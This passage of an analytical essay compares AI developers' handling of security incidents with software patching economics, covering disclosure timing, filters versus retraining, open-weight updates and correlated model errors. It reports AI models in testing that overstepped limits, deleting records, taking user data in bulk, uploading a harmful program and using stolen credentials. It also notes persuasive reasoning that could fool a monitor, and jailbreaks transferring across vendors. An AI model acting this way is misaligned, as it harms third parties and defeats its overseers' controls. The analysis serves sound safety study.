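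Journalists' questions and Irregular's notice could explain Meta's and Google's timing just as well as their rivals' actions could. The incidents also differed in severity. One of Anthropic's models downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, while Google had less to report and may have felt less need to hurry.

Patch time would make the incidents look better than they were. Anthropic stopped the tests on the day it first saw signs of trouble, but the earliest break-in had happened about six months earlier, in January. Counting disclosures would also be misleading, because a company that never looked for incidents would have had none to disclose. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for its July report and later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity.

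The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead said in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that security was becoming more important to customers choosing technology partners after these events. If he is right, a developer has more to lose from an incident, which gives it more reason to prevent incidents but also more reason not to disclose them.

### A fault with no single location

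Irregular's error was in one place and took one change to correct, but the models' behaviour was much harder to repair. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which it said had believed they were in a simulation. In September it revised that view, concluding that its models had been reckless in pursuing their task and had explained away strong evidence that they were on the real internet.

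The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a harmful program to a public software library. Anthropic searched the model's training but could not find a single cause. It thinks later changes to training have helped. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This is a large improvement, but few software vendors would call a flaw fixed if it still appeared 30% of the time. Anthropic also warns that models may behave differently in the real world than in a simulation.

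Checking a repair is also a statistical problem. With ordinary software, an engineer can often repeat the input that caused a failure and confirm that it no longer does. An AI model can handle the same input well once and badly the next time. Another Anthropic model stopped its attack after writing in its reasoning that the target was real, but when researchers reran the episode from earlier points, it usually continued. A model that misbehaves 30% of the time has a 17% chance of passing five tests in a row. One that fails once in 1,000 tasks still has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row, and at a million tasks a day it would fail about 1,000 times.

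Filters can cover part of the gap. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the persuasive reasoning would have led the monitor to treat the test as a simulation.

It is difficult to say when an AI developer has finished fixing a flaw. A researcher might record a patch time of one day if a filter counts as a fix, several months if only a retrained model counts, or no patch time if the flaw has to disappear.

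### Patches that attackers can read

Attackers can now use AI to exploit software patches much faster. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security researcher Himanshu Anand used a language model to turn a published patch into a working attack in half an hour, a task that used to take experienced specialists days. Anand also reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Another researcher had agreed with several Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days, but others found and published the same type of flaw within hours. These are a few striking cases and may not be typical.

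If attackers now work out flaws from patches more quickly, sharing a flaw with a rival that patches faster has become more dangerous. The median gap between patches in *The Attack of the Clones* was 11 days. If attackers once took five days to work out the flaw from the first patch, the slower vendor's users were in extra danger for six days. Now they would be in extra danger for nearly all 11. Arora and colleagues' disclosure threat should therefore be stronger today than in the data from 2000 to 2003, at least for programs that people install on their own machines.

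The pressure to quickly fix a flaw shared with a rival is probably weaker for AI models that run on the developer's servers. Outsiders can't download the old and new versions and compare them, so a rival's repair reveals little about the flaw. Customers can't easily see the repair either, so they have trouble noticing that their own provider is late. Both pressures in the shared-flaw study depend on someone noticing the patch, so having a rival with the same flaw may not hurry AI developers much unless they announce their repairs.

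Hosting a model has a clear advantage because the developer can change it for everyone at once, including customers who would have neglected to install a patch. A bad change would also reach everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty software update did in 2024. But developers often let business customers stay on an older version so that their products don't change without warning, and a repair may not reach those customers until they switch to a newer one.

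Open-weight models lack this advantage because the developer can publish a better version but can't recall the copies people already have. If 1,000 companies ran their own copies and updated as slowly as the organisations in the web-server study, about 760 would still have the flaw six months later. Someone who wants the model for an attack would never update, so a patch doesn't prevent deliberate misuse.

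Even an instant repair can come too late for some kinds of harm. The program that Mythos 5 uploaded was public for only about an hour before the library's security system removed it. In that time 15 real systems ran it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. Closing the hole afterwards could not make that information secret again. The damage in this case was limited, but a repair would also come too late if a model had already helped someone make a biological weapon. For large-scale harm, patch time measures how quickly a developer prevents a repeat, which is useful only if the first occurrence is survivable.

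### Costs and customers

Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta compare the browser wars of the 1990s with today's AI market in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (2026). Two of the differences they describe affect how far Jo's browser results apply to AI.

Serving one more browser user costs almost nothing, while every AI answer uses computing power and electricity. An AI developer therefore loses less than a browser maker when a user who brings in the same revenue leaves. If a browser user brings in $1 a month, the maker loses about $1 when that user leaves. If a free chatbot user brings in $1 a month but costs 80 cents to serve, the developer loses only 20 cents. The developer may still want the user for other reasons, such as future subscriptions, but it has less immediate reason to please them.

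The cost per use also affects the choice of fix. Retraining is like a software patch because the developer pays for it once, while a filter that checks every answer costs more as use grows. Suppose retraining costs $5 million and a filter costs a twentieth of a cent per answer. A developer that provides two billion answers a month would pay $1 million a month for the filter, so retraining would be cheaper after five months. With a tenth as many answers, retraining would take more than four years to become cheaper. *Sell First, Fix Later* argues that a vendor with many customers can repair a fault cheaply for all of them, which therefore applies to retraining but not to filters.

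The other difference is that many people use more than one AI model. Most browser users stuck with one default, but Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that one in five AI users has several apps. These people can compare answers and shift their use without learning a new product. If only they ever switched, 80% of users would be loyal, and in Jo's model each product's security would be 45% of its level with no loyal users. That is probably too pessimistic, because someone with a single app can also open another for free. But Chan and colleagues expect businesses to find switching harder once they have built a model into their systems and trained staff to use it.

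Using several models helps people judge everyday failures, such as a wrong answer that a second model gets right, but not the risk of a catastrophe.

### Different developers, the same mistakes

A second model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one set of benchmark questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above chance. Models from the same developer tended to have more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers and had different designs, so errors may become more correlated as models improve.

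Correlated errors can make checking one model against another much less reliable. Suppose a hospital asks two models the same question and investigates whenever they disagree. Each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If one is wrong in half the cases where the other is, both are wrong in 5%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the hospital misses an error in 3% of all cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

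Different developers' models can also share security flaws. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found ways around the safety training of freely downloadable models, and some of these methods also worked on commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though success rates varied widely. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws universal. These flaws are one reason a report to a single developer isn't enough.

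The monoculture argument about Windows depended on a second vendor offering a different system. A second AI vendor may offer a model trained on much of the same text by similar methods, and may use the same suppliers. Four competing developers relied on Irregular, so one firm's error exposed outsiders to all four companies' models. In an HHI calculated from their market shares, the developers would have counted as four independent sources of risk.
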